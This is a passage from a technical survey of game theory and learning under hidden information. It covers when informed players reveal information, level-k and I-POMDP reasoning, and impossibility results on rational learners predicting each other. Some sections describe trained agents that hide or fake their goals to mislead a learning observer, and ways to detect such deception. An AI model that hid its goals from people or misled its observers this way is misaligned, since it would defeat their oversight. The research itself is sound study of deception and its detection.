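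The opponent should reveal everything if it loses 1 at Bottom-Right in A and at Top-Left in B, with 0 everywhere else. Playing Top in A and Bottom in B reveals the game, but the learner can't use this because the opponent's row contains only zeros. If the opponent ignored its information, it would lose an average of 1/4 a round when the two games are equally likely. Here u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between, so cav u is 0 throughout.

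The remaining example has three columns:

| Opponent's payoff | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game A, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game B, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game B, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A learner that knows which game it is in can hold the opponent to 0 by playing Middle in A and Left in B. If it learns nothing about which game it is in, it can still hold the opponent to 0 by playing Right, where the payoffs of the two games cancel out. The opponent does best by revealing part of what it knows. It picks Top with probability 3/4 in game A and 1/4 in game B, then plays the chosen row forever. If the learner sees Top, its belief in A rises to 3/4. The average payoffs in the top row are then 3, 1 and 1, so the opponent earns at least 1. The same holds for Bottom by symmetry.

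This works in general because the opponent can control the learner's belief, as long as the beliefs it produces average out to p. To produce belief pₛ with probability λₛ, it sends signal s with probability λₛ · pₛ / p in game A and λₛ · (1 − pₛ) / (1 − p) in game B. It then plays as if it had no further information and earns Σ λₛ · u(pₛ) on average. The most it can earn this way is cav u(p).

It can't do much better, because using information means giving it away. Renault shows that over T rounds the opponent's average payoff is at most

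cav u(p) + 2M · √(p(1 − p)) / √T,

where M is the size of the largest payoff. In the example with nothing to reveal, that is 0.35 for 100 rounds and 0.26 for 10,000.

The proof of this bound relies on the learner updating its belief correctly, which requires knowing the opponent's strategy. A real learner doesn't know that strategy, but Renault describes a policy that doesn't need it. The learner tracks what the opponent would have earned on average if the game were A and if it were B, and chooses its actions to bring both averages down to fixed targets at once. In the long run, this holds the opponent to about cav u(p), whatever its strategy. The learner still has to know both payoff tables.

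The theorem doesn't cover the courier game directly, since the neutral agent has no payoffs and isn't playing against anyone. But the same trade-off applies. Over many rounds with equal stakes, the rival would lose 8 a round by imitating the neutral agent against a courier that uses L, compared with 3.75 by playing its minimax mix, so it has no reason to hide for long.

Changing other assumptions of the standard model can also change the results. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, replaces the single learner with a series of short-lived ones. If they see past actions imperfectly, the informed player can sometimes earn more than in the standard model. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, allow goals other than a high average payoff, as long as they depend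 only on long-run behaviour. The most the informed player can guarantee is still cav u(p), and it still needs to reveal information only once, at the start. However, the uninformed player may no longer be able to prevent the informed player from getting more.

### When to stop hiding

In a game with movement, the opponent also has to decide when to reveal its goal, because a runner who heads for the wrong target for too long won't reach the right one. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*, trained programs for such games. In one game, two players move on a plane, and only one knows which of two targets counts. The informed player tries to finish closer to that target than the other player does. In equilibrium, it heads for a point between the targets, as though it didn't know which one counted, until a critical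 moment when it turns toward the correct one. In the case tested, the theoretical critical moment was 0.5 seconds, and the trained player turned at 0.60 seconds on average.

The same method handled a simulated American football play with 11 players on each side. The attacking team knows whether it will push forward with a running back or throw the ball, and the defenders have to guess. The trained attackers hid their choice for half a second. Ghimire and colleagues compare this with coaches' estimates that a real play becomes clear after about one second.

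Such a game would normally be too large to solve, with about 10⁴⁴⁰ possible courses even if each component of a player's movement can take only ten values. Ghimire and colleagues prove that the informed player never needs to randomise among more actions than there are types. With two types and ten time steps, that leaves at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 courses to examine when working out the attackers' strategy. The proof assumes that both sides know the possible payoffs and the odds, and see each other's movements exactly. Random disturbances would also stop the informed player from controlling the other side's belief precisely.

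### Learned deception against an observer that learns

Researchers can train agents to mislead by rewarding them for an observer's mistakes. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes between hiding a goal, by choosing actions that would suit several goals, and acting out a false one. Acting out a false goal often earns less reward in the short term, but its effect is stronger and lasts longer. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly distinguishes "equivocal" deception, which makes a true and a false set of goals seem equally likely to the observer, from "targeted" deception, which leads the observer to infer a chosen false set.

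Most agents that hide their goals face an observer that never improves. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested what happens when the observer learns. An agent travels across a grid to one of five possible destinations. The observer, a neural network, sees the first 40% to 60% of the route and guesses the destination. After each of 400 trips, the observer retrains on the full route and true destination, and the agent learns what the observer had guessed.

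An agent with a fixed deceptive strategy did well at first, because the observer had trained only on honest routes. But the agent kept making the same detours, and the observer soon learned what they meant. Agents that adjusted their strategy after each trip also became less effective, because they were always responding to the observer's previous version. Cao and colleagues' agent makes a further adjustment every two trips to anticipate how the observer will change. The observer assigned a lower probability to the true destination with this agent than with any other, though the agent's routes were slightly longer.

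Even this agent couldn't escape the observer's learning entirely. In another test, pirates chased the agent by heading for the destination that the observer thought most likely. The pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the observer learned from more trips, though the rate rose most slowly for the one that anticipated. An observer that keeps retraining can therefore get better at countering a deceiver without any theory of deception. Here, though, the observer found out the true destination after every trip, which many learners can't do, and the deceiver could see the observer's predictions, which is also unusual.

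### Noticing deception without understanding it

A learner that never finds out its opponent's goals can still check whether the opponent behaves like any of the types it has in mind. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates a game in which a sender offers a receiver a share of some money in each of 12 rounds. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver believes that the sender either makes random offers or starts low and offers more after a refusal. Refusing low offers can lead the second type to offer more, but a random sender won't respond to refusals, so the receiver should accept whatever it offers.

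A more sophisticated sender exploits this by opening with a fairly high offer, which the receiver takes as a sign of a random sender, and then cutting its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to produce that sequence as any other, so the receiver keeps believing the sender is random and goes on accepting. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

Alon and colleagues give the receiver two checks. The first uses a file-compression program to test whether the offers are as varied as a random sender's would be, since a repetitive record compresses too well. The second tests whether the receiver's total reward is in the range expected from that type of sender. If no type on its list passes, the receiver refuses every offer from then on, a policy called a grim trigger. In a zero-sum game, it would switch to its minimax policy instead.

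The deceiver in these simulations knows about the checks and still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total reward plausible, which narrows the gap between their earnings. But when the checks are strict, the receiver often mistakes a truly random sender for a deceiver and turns down money it should have taken.

Neither check would be likely to catch the courier's rival. When it hides, it behaves almost exactly like a neutral agent until the round that matters, when it is too late to respond. The courier's only protection is to give little weight to good behaviour in rounds where a rival would also have behaved well.

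Better observation doesn't necessarily end deception. In Hendricks and McAfee's *Feints*, an attacker divides its resources between the attack and misleading the defender about its plans. If the defender gets only a vague signal of those plans, the attacker always puts more into the attack than into misdirection. If the signal is revealing, the attacker feints only some of the time, but when it does, it spends more than half its resources on the feint.

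## Reasoning about an opponent that reasons about you

In an equilibrium, each side's expectations about the other are correct by assumption. But a learner that meets a stranger has to work out what the stranger expects. If a courier is sure it faces a rival, its best gate depends on what the rival expects of it, which depends on what the rival thinks the courier expects, and so on. Thinking longer doesn't settle which gate to choose. A rival that expects the courier at L will be at L, so the courier should choose R. But a rival that foresees this will be at R, so the courier should choose L.

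### Hierarchies of beliefs

Game theorists sort these beliefs by order. A player's first-order belief is a probability distribution over the facts of the game, such as the payoffs. A second-order belief covers those facts and the other player's first-order beliefs, and a third-order belief also covers the other player's second-order beliefs. The infinite sequence is called a belief hierarchy. The orders have to be coherent, which means that a higher-order belief assigns the same probabilities as a lower-order one to everything they both cover.

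Harsanyi's types are a compact way of writing such hierarchies. If the negotiators Anna and Ben each know how the other assigns probabilities, the single label "tough Anna" fixes her beliefs of every order. She gives a probability of 3/4 to Ben being tough, and she is certain that he gives 1/2 to her being tough. She is therefore also certain that he gives 1/2 to her assigning 3/4 to his being tough and 1/2 to her assigning 1/4, and so on without end.

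Harsanyi's conversion left open whether types could describe every hierarchy that players might have. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, gave the formal model that answers this. Let Θ be the set of possible facts and T the set of all coherent hierarchies. If it is common knowledge that everyone's beliefs are coherent, each hierarchy in T corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over Θ and the other player's hierarchies:

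T ≅ Δ(Θ × T),

where Δ stands for the set of probability distributions. The regress closes, because a player's place in T already contains everything that player believes about the other's place in T. Game theorists call T the universal type space.

Mertens and Zamir also showed that a game with finitely many states can approximate any game of this kind. However, close beliefs don't guarantee similar behaviour, so this result doesn't make it safe for a learner to ignore beliefs above some high order.

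### The electronic mail game

The standard example comes from Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). The payoffs below are from a version that Strzalecki (2014) analyses in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*.

Two generals, A and B, each decide whether to attack an enemy that is equally likely to be strong or weak. A general who attacks a strong enemy loses 2. If the enemy is weak, each general gains 1 when both attack, but a general who attacks alone loses 2. A general who doesn't attack gets 0. If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, so that both knew it, both knew that both knew it, and so on forever, attacking together would be an equilibrium.

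Only A learns how strong the enemy is. If it is weak, A's computer sends B's computer a message. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of going missing, which ends the exchange, so an average of 99 messages get through. Even so, the generals never attack:

1. If the enemy is strong, A stays put.
2. If B has received nothing, the enemy is strong with probability 0.99, so B stays put.
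3. Suppose A has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message or the reply went missing. The message is slightly more likely, with probability 0.5025, because a reply can go missing only if the message arrived. In that case B stays put, so attacking earns A at most 0.5025 · (−2) + 0.4975 · 1 = −0.51, and A stays put.
4. Suppose B has received one message and then nothing more. By the same calculation, it is more likely than not that B's reply went missing. A is then in the position of step 3 and stays put, so B does too.

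The same argument applies after any number of messages. After a hundred messages, the generals have dozens of layers of "I know that you know". An observer who stopped counting there and treated the enemy's weakness as common knowledge would conclude that the generals could attack, but the full hierarchy rules out an attack.

Later papers disagree about how much the depth of knowledge matters. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds with more realistic message timing and in groups of more than two. But *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* finds that two players can coordinate without many layers of knowledge if a mediator informs both in the same way and messages rarely fail. On this evidence, how players are informed may matter more than how many layers of knowledge they gain.

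People don't play the game as the theory predicts, at least at first. Strzalecki describes an experiment, reported by Colin Camerer, in which people played a version with a maximum number of messages. In the early rounds few held back, and nobody did after seeing six or more messages. With practice they wanted more and more messages before attacking, until they wanted more than the game allowed. Limited reasoning fits their early play, but the equilibrium is a better fit once they have practiced.

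### Level-k reasoning

Level-k models limit the depth directly. They start with a level-0 policy π₀ and a level-0 strategy σ₀, which take no account of the other player. For every k from 1 upwards,

πₖ is a best response to σₖ₋₁, and σₖ is a best response to πₖ₋₁.

Each player thus assumes that the other reasons exactly one step less.

Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players choose at random and average 50. A level-1 player therefore picks 33.33, a level-2 player 22.22, a level-3 player 14.81 and a level-4 player 9.88. As the level rises, the numbers approach 0, which is what everyone picks in the only equilibrium.

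In the courier game, the levels don't approach the equilibrium. Suppose that at level 0 both the courier and the rival toss a coin.

| Level | Courier | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | coin toss | coin toss |
| 1 | L | L |
| 2 | R | L |
| 3 | R | R |
| 4 | L | R |
| 5 | L | L |

Level 5 repeats level 1, so the levels cycle forever and never reach the security mix. A level-2 courier earns 6 a round against a level-1 rival but nothing against a level-3 rival.

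In a related model, the cognitive hierarchy, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. In the number game, a player who thinks half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of 41.67 and picks two thirds of that, or 27.78.

The choice between these models changes the outcome of the e-mail game. Suppose level-0 generals always attack. If every general expects the other to be exactly one level lower, a level-k general needs about k/2 messages before attacking, so the number required grows without limit as k increases. Strzalecki proves that if high-level generals give enough weight to much lower levels, there is a single number of messages after which generals of every level can attack. This holds even if some generals reason without limit, as long as they make up fewer than a third. But if level-0 generals never attack, nobody at any level does, so the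 prediction depends on a guess about how players who don't reason at all will behave.

Levels also describe how researchers train programs. Garrido-Merchán points out that a program trained against a frozen opponent is one level above it, and that training against saved copies of past opponents produces something close to a cognitive hierarchy. The cyclic adversary was one level above KataGo by this definition, but amateurs can beat the adversary, so a higher level does not necessarily mean better play.

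### Interactive POMDPs

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) extends the POMDP to give a rule for revising beliefs during play, which level-k reasoning lacks. In the resulting interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), the learner holds beliefs about interactive states, which are pairs (s, m) where s is a state of the environment and m is a model of the other agent.

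The learner's model of the other agent can be simple, such as "picks every action equally often". An intentional model contains the other agent's goal, what it can observe and what it currently believes, and the agent is assumed to act optimally given these. The other agent's beliefs may include models of the learner, so the nesting could go on forever. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore limit it to a chosen level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the environment and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent about agents up to level 1, and so on.

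Suppose the learner takes action aᵢ and observes oᵢ, while the other agent takes an action aⱼ and makes an observation oⱼ that the learner does not see. Writing a for the two actions together, the new probability of the interactive state (s′, m′) is proportional to

Σ b(s, m) · P(aⱼ | m) · P(s′ | s, a) · P(oᵢ | s′, a) · P(oⱼ | s′, a) · U(m′ | m, aⱼ, oⱼ),

summed over s, m, aⱼ and oⱼ. The last factor, U, is 1 if an agent described by m would be described by m′ after doing aⱼ and observing oⱼ, and 0 otherwise. To find P(aⱼ | m), the learner has to solve the other agent's planning problem. To find U, it has to carry out the other agent's belief update inside its own.

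Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give an example in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. An agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. When either agent opens a door, the tiger reappears behind a random door, and the other agent usually hears the door creak.

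Suppose the learner doesn't know where the tiger is and knows that the other agent doesn't either. The learner listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak. It works out that an agent with no information should listen, so the other agent must have heard a growl too. That agent now assigns a probability of either 0.85 or 0.15 to the tiger being on the left, depending on which side its growl came from.

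| Tiger | Other agent's belief in "left" | Probability before counting the learner's growl | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.4250 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.0750 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.0750 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.4250 | 0.1275 |

The learner now gives a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, and 0.745 to the other agent also thinking the left is more likely.

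This is useful because what the learner has heard becomes useless if the other agent opens a door. In a version where the learner starts with no idea what the other agent believes, after one round of listening it predicts that the other agent will listen again with probability 0.966. A POMDP that treats the other agent as fixed noise assigns this a probability of 0.8 in every round. When three rounds remain, the I-POMDP learner has a higher expected reward. The example is gentler than a real conflict because neither agent's reward depends directly on the other's actions.

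Planning takes a lot of computation because the models are nested. If the learner considers M models at each level, planning at level l means solving on the order of Mˡ POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. The learner's beliefs also grow, because each observation the other agent might have made leads to a different model of it. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) notes that in one established solution method, the dimension of the learner's belief grows exponentially with the number of steps the other agent plans ahead.

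In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) reduce the computation needed for the beliefs with a particle filter, which replaces a full probability distribution with a sample of possibilities. Each possibility includes a model of the other agent, whose own beliefs are also a sample, and so on down the levels. The particle filter does not reduce the number of possible plans.

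### How hard planning is in a POSG

Planning would be hard even without nested beliefs. The table shows the complexity of exact planning when the agents know the rules. Every row except the top one is for planning over a limited number of steps.

| Who plans | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the full state | P-complete |
| One agent with partial observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Several agents with a common goal | NEXP-complete |
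| Two competing teams | NEXPᴺᴾ-complete |

A computer can solve P-complete problems in time that grows polynomially with their size. PSPACE-complete problems need only a polynomial amount of memory, but all known methods for solving them can take exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no method that solves every case in polynomial time.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Competition adds complexity*, study how hard it is to decide whether a team has policies that earn each member a positive expected reward whatever the opponents do. A computer could guess the team's policies, which may be exponentially long, but because the team has opponents, it would then have to check that no reply defeats them. Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove that the problem is this hard for teams of at least two. Allen, in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic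 Games*, extends the result to teams of any size, under one definition of rational competition.

Planning becomes NP-complete if agents with a common goal react only to their latest observation. With no limit on the number of steps, planning is undecidable even for one agent with partial observations, meaning that no program can solve every case.

Equilibria can be hard to compute. According to *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, it is PSPACE-hard to determine whether a stochastic game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, even if the players see nothing of the game as it unfolds. Two-player zero-sum games are easier if the players forget nothing, because a computer can then find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, which lists every possible course of play. But the tree may be exponentially larger than the rules that generate it.

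All of these results concern exact solutions in the worst case, so a program may still find a good approximate policy for a particular game.

### Pursuing an evader of unknown level

A learner can avoid much of the planning during play by preparing its responses in advance. Kalanther and colleagues did this for the pursuit game described earlier, in which two pursuers share what they see on a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles. One pursuer flies above the buildings and has a wide view. The other has a narrower view but is the only one that can catch the evader. The evader tries to reach a destination the pursuers don't know.

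The researchers trained evaders at levels 0 to 8 and nine pursuit policies, each an approximate best response to one evader. When the pursuers used one policy throughout, the policy matched to the evader's level won more often than the alternatives, by an average of 32%.

In the main experiment, the pursuers could switch between the nine policies at every step. Kalanther and colleagues compared three ways of choosing:

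- An offline classifier estimates the evader's level from the history so far, and the pursuers use the policy paired with it. The classifier learned from games in which the pursuers never switched policy.
- An on-policy classifier works the same way but learned from games that its own choices had produced.
- A reward-trained selector learned by reinforcement learning which policy to use, without having to name a level.

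The reward-trained selector earned 11.2% more than the on-policy classifier and 19.8% more than the offline one. The offline classifier's accuracy began to fall after about five steps, probably because switching policies had produced histories unlike those in its training data. The on-policy classifier generally became more accurate as a game went on.

Identifying the opponent's level may not lead to the best action, partly because the best response to the most likely level can be the wrong choice while the learner is still unsure. Suppose the courier assigns probability 0.55 to a level-2 rival, which stands at L, and 0.45 to a level-3 rival, which stands at R. The best response to the more likely rival is R, which earns 0.55 · 6 = 3.3 on average, but L earns 0.45 · 10 = 4.5.

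Even a learner that is certain of its opponent's level can have trouble, because each pursuit policy learned to respond from the start of a game. After other policies have been in control for a while, the pursuers may be in positions that rarely or never came up in the paired policy's training. The reward-trained selector used the paired policy only some of the time, and late in the game no more often than chance. The nine policies acted quite differently in these situations, so the selector wasn't choosing among near-copies.

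Kalanther and colleagues also tested pursuers that follow a classifier at first, then learn the evader's true level and switch permanently to the paired policy. The later the pursuers learned the level, the less they earned, and after a long delay they earned less than the reward-trained selector. This test is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the decline would occur even if the paired policy worked perfectly from any position. Pursuers that learn the level only at the very end have followed the classifier for the whole game, and the classifiers were already known to earn less.

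The selector performed about as well as a policy trained directly on the pursuers' movements, with 60% fewer training steps, not counting those used to train the nine policies. But every evader in the tests came from one of the nine levels the selector had trained against.

### Opponents that fit no level

Real opponents may not fit any level. Strzalecki cites experiments with games in which level-k models predicted people's choices poorly, and the players of the e-mail game changed their behaviour with practice. The player who picked 27.78 in the number game reasoned sensibly by responding to a mixture of levels, but no level-k player picks that number. A rival that plays its minimax mix doesn't fit any level either.

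A learner also cannot cover every case with one sufficiently rich model. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* generalises Harsanyi's types to players who may reason to any finite or infinite depth, and shows that no universal type space contains all the type spaces of this kind.

Kalanther and colleagues propose choosing among the trained responses without assuming that the opponent's level determines which one to play. The selector could then use any response that happened to work, even against an opponent of no particular level. Whether this would work well is untested, and the failures of strategy libraries against opponents they don't cover are a reason for doubt.

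A level-k reasoner also always assumes its opponent is less sophisticated than itself, so when two of them meet, they can't both be right. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept that their agents may fail to predict an opponent that reasons more deeply than they do. Removing the limit on depth doesn't help, because a complete model of the opponent would have to include the opponent's model of the learner. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this circularity to the halting problem, where it has been proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop. Theorists have proposed hypothetical devices called reflective oracles to avoid the circularity.

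## Why rational learners can fail to predict each other

Two players who cannot deduce each other's expectations may still learn them from experience. If they play repeatedly, each can start with a guess about the other and correct it after every round. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players learn to predict each other, provided that neither has ruled out what the other actually does.

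### The grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem covers players who repeat the same game forever and see each other's actions. Each player knows its own payoffs but may know nothing about the others'. Each starts with a prior belief about the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response to it. The theorem also requires a "grain of truth", which means that each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Under these conditions, the players' forecasts become accurate over time and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

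To see why a tiny probability is enough, suppose a player gives the true strategy a prior weight of w. The probability that the player assigned in advance to the record of play can then never fall below w times the record's true probability, and persistent bad forecasts would push it below that floor. If the opponent has two actions, pₜ is the forecast probability of one of them in round t, and qₜ is its actual probability, then

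Σ E[(pₜ − qₜ)²] ≤ ½ · ln(1/w), summed over all rounds.

If w is one in a million, the right-hand side is 6.9, so on average the forecast is off by 0.1 or more in at most 691 rounds of the endless game. The player may still be wrong about how the opponent would react to moves that nobody ever makes.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) restates Kalai and Lehrer's example of a class of strategies that meets the condition. The example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A grim-trigger strategy gₜ cooperates for t rounds and then defects forever, but if either player defects earlier, it begins defecting forever at once. The class contains gₜ for every finite t, as well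 as g∞, which never defects first.

Suppose a player believes that its opponent is using some strategy from this class. Once either player has defected, the player expects its opponent to defect forever, and its best response is to do the same. Until then, it only has to decide when to defect, if at all, so its best response is another grim-trigger strategy. If both players give every strategy in the class some weight, each will choose a strategy that the other has given weight, and the theorem applies.

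Rational learners can fail to predict each other if their beliefs leave out a single strategy. Suppose each player is sure that the other will defect first at some point, with a 10% chance in every round, and so gives no weight to g∞, the strategy of cooperating until the other defects. If the players value each round's reward at 95% of the previous round's, g∞ is worth 31.7 in total and defecting at once is worth 23.6. Both therefore choose g∞, the one strategy that the other has ruled out. They cooperate forever, but each still expects a defection with probability 0.1 in every round, even after ten thousand rounds of cooperation. The error does not lower their rewards here.

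### Best responses that the other player has ruled out

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, explains why no player can prepare for every strategy, even by ruling none out. For any rule that forecasts whether an opponent will go left or right, there is a strategy that goes left when the rule gives "left" a probability of at most 1/2, and right otherwise. Against that strategy, the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. To be able to learn, a player therefore has to concentrate its beliefs on some smaller set of strategies, and the other player's best response may lie outside that set.

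Suppose the courier and a rival each believe that the other chooses L with some fixed probability, and at first consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the other has chosen L in k of the first n rounds, the forecast probability of L in the next round is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The courier goes through L if its forecast is below 0.625, and the rival guards L if its forecast is above 0.375.

| Round | Courier's forecast that the rival is at L | Where the rival goes | Rival's forecast that the courier is at L | Where the courier goes |
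|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | L | 0.50 | L |
| 2 | 0.67 | L | 0.67 | R |
| 3 | 0.75 | L | 0.50 | R |
| 4 | 0.80 | L | 0.40 | R |
| 5 | 0.83 | R | 0.33 | R |
| 6 | 0.71 | R | 0.29 | R |

Each player expects the other to pick a gate at random, but both follow definite rules that depend on the whole record. These rules are more complicated than anything either player considered possible. Like a level-k reasoner, each player assumes its opponent is simpler than itself.

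A richer set of strategies would not solve the problem. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves that for many games, no set of strategies can have all three of these properties:

- Learnability: if both players use strategies from the set, their forecasts become accurate in nearly all rounds.
- Diversity: if the set contains a strategy for one player, it also contains simple variants for the other, such as the same rule with L and R swapped. For every strategy that randomises, it contains a similar one that does not.
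- Consistency: each player has a best response, or something very close to one, within the set.

The proof gives each strategy an "evil twin". Suppose the courier is considering a plan that specifies a gate for every possible record. The twin is a rival that follows the same plan, so it stands at the courier's gate every time. Diversity means that the courier considers this twin possible, and learnability means that a courier that met the twin would come to predict it. The courier would then see that its plan earns 0 a round, while a random mix would earn 3.75. A best response has to remain one after every record the player thought possible, so the plan was not a best response. Randomising within the set doesn't help, because a random plan can be a best response only if every definite plan it might produce is one too.

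If both players consider only strategies that remember the last ten rounds, their best responses will need a longer memory. Extending the limit to twenty rounds doesn't help, because their best responses will then need to remember more than twenty.

The argument fails when a player has an action that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. Defecting is such an action in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so the argument does not apply to Kalai and Lehrer's example. If neither player has such an action, Nachbar's theorem applies to sufficiently impatient players. It applies to players of any patience if the most each can guarantee with a single fixed action is less than the least it could get by responding optimally to a known mix of the opponent's actions. In the courier game, the courier can guarantee only 0 with a fixed action, but could get at least 3.75 by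 responding optimally to a known mix.

Nachbar allows that players can predict each other if their beliefs already fit together, as in an equilibrium. But caution alone doesn't produce such beliefs, so players need some agreement before learning starts. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a much larger class of strategies that contains its own best responses.

### Matching pennies for prizes

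Nachbar's theorem does not rule out that some unusual set of beliefs would do better. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, rule this out for certain games without restricting what the players believe or how they learn.

In matching pennies, players A and B each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same time. A wins if the coins match and B wins if they don't. If the loser pays the winner a dollar, and both care only about the money, the only equilibrium is for each to choose heads with probability 1/2. In that equilibrium, neither knows which side the other will choose, but both know the probabilities, which is all that good prediction requires.

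Foster and Young replace the dollar with prizes that the loser has to buy for the winner.

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| A plays tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milkshake |

Both players like all the prizes and dislike paying, but neither knows how much the other values each prize. Their tastes never change, and they play once a day. For now, we assume they care only about that day's result.

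B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and tails is next. If A predicts tails, A's best response is to play tails with certainty. If B is also a good predictor, B foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. The same happens with any prediction that leads a player to choose heads or tails with certainty. In matching pennies, whichever faces the players choose, one of them would do better by switching, so they can predict each other well only if they randomise.

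But a rational player randomises only if both sides of the coin are worth exactly the same to it. Suppose the record leads B to expect heads from A with probability 0.127. Writing u for how much B values each outcome, B will randomise only if

0.127 · u(buy cone) + 0.873 · u(eat chips) = 0.127 · u(drink coke) + 0.873 · u(buy shake).

The left side is B's expected payoff from heads, and the right side is its expected payoff from tails. If the two differ, B always picks the option with the higher payoff. Likewise, if the courier forecasts the rival at L with probability 0.6, its expected payoff is 4 from L and 3.6 from R, so it chooses L. It would randomise only if the payoff at L were exactly 9 instead of 10.

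Suppose B's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range. Any single equation of this kind then holds with probability zero, because B's forecast after a given record of play doesn't vary with B's tastes. The forecast depends only on that record and B's initial beliefs. B's tastes tell B nothing about A, who doesn't know them and can't act on them. After ten days there are 4¹⁰ possible records, so there are at most about a million different forecasts, each with its own equation. The probability that at least one of these equations holds is still zero, and it remains zero when the equations for all later days are included.

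So each day, at least one player makes a bad prediction. Foster and Young credit the economist James Jordan with this kind of argument about players who care only about the present.

### Players who plan ahead

Foster and Young's proof rules out the possibility that players who care about the future will take a loss today to influence tomorrow's play, or settle into a deterministic, easily predicted pattern. In their version of matching pennies, the payoff is about 1 for winning and about −1 for losing, and each payoff shifts randomly once, before play begins, by at most λ/2.

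1. Suppose both players learn to predict. Then at some point there must be a run of m rounds in which both forecasts are very likely to be nearly exact.
2. Either player can secure at least −λ/2 a round by tossing a fair coin, and the two players' payoffs in a round never add up to more than λ. Since their forecasts are accurate, neither can expect much more than zero.
3. If A were almost certain to play heads, B would foresee it. B could then win nearly 1 in that round and toss a coin in every later one, which is more than step 2 allows. So both players must randomise in every one of the m rounds.
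4. A player willing to randomise throughout must expect the same from playing heads m times as from playing tails m times, with the best possible play afterwards in both cases. Raising the payoffs for heads makes the first plan better, and if m is large, the rounds after the run matter too little to make up the difference. With the other payoffs fixed, at most one value makes the plans equal, and chance picks that value with probability zero.

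The full theorem covers every finite two-player zero-sum game in which both players randomize over all their actions in every equilibrium. If the random shifts in the payoffs are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds however patient the players are and for any learning rule based on the actions they observe.

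The definition of learning to predict is undemanding. Let pₜ be a player's forecast for round t and qₜ the probabilities with which the opponent is really choosing. The player learns to predict if

(|p₁ − q₁|² + … + |p_T − q_T|²) / T → 0 as T grows.

This standard allows any number of bad forecasts as long as they become rare, and it requires players to predict only the probabilities of random actions, not their outcomes. Both players also see every action and know the distribution from which the payoffs were drawn. Only the exact payoffs are hidden, so better observation of the opponent's moves wouldn't remove the problem.

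It is less clear how often the forecasts fail. In Foster and Young's working paper, someone makes a serious error "in almost every time period", while the abstract of the published version, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), has only "a positive fraction of the time". Either frequency would prevent learning as they define it.

The result is compatible with Kalai and Lehrer's finding that players in equilibrium of a game with unknown payoffs eventually play as if they knew each other's payoffs. The two results differ in whether players' priors contain a grain of truth, meaning some weight on the actual opponent. A prior can give some weight to every possible opponent when chance picks the opponent's payoffs from a finite list. But in a continuous range each exact set of payoffs has probability zero, so a prior can be correct about the whole range and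 still give no weight to the actual opponent.

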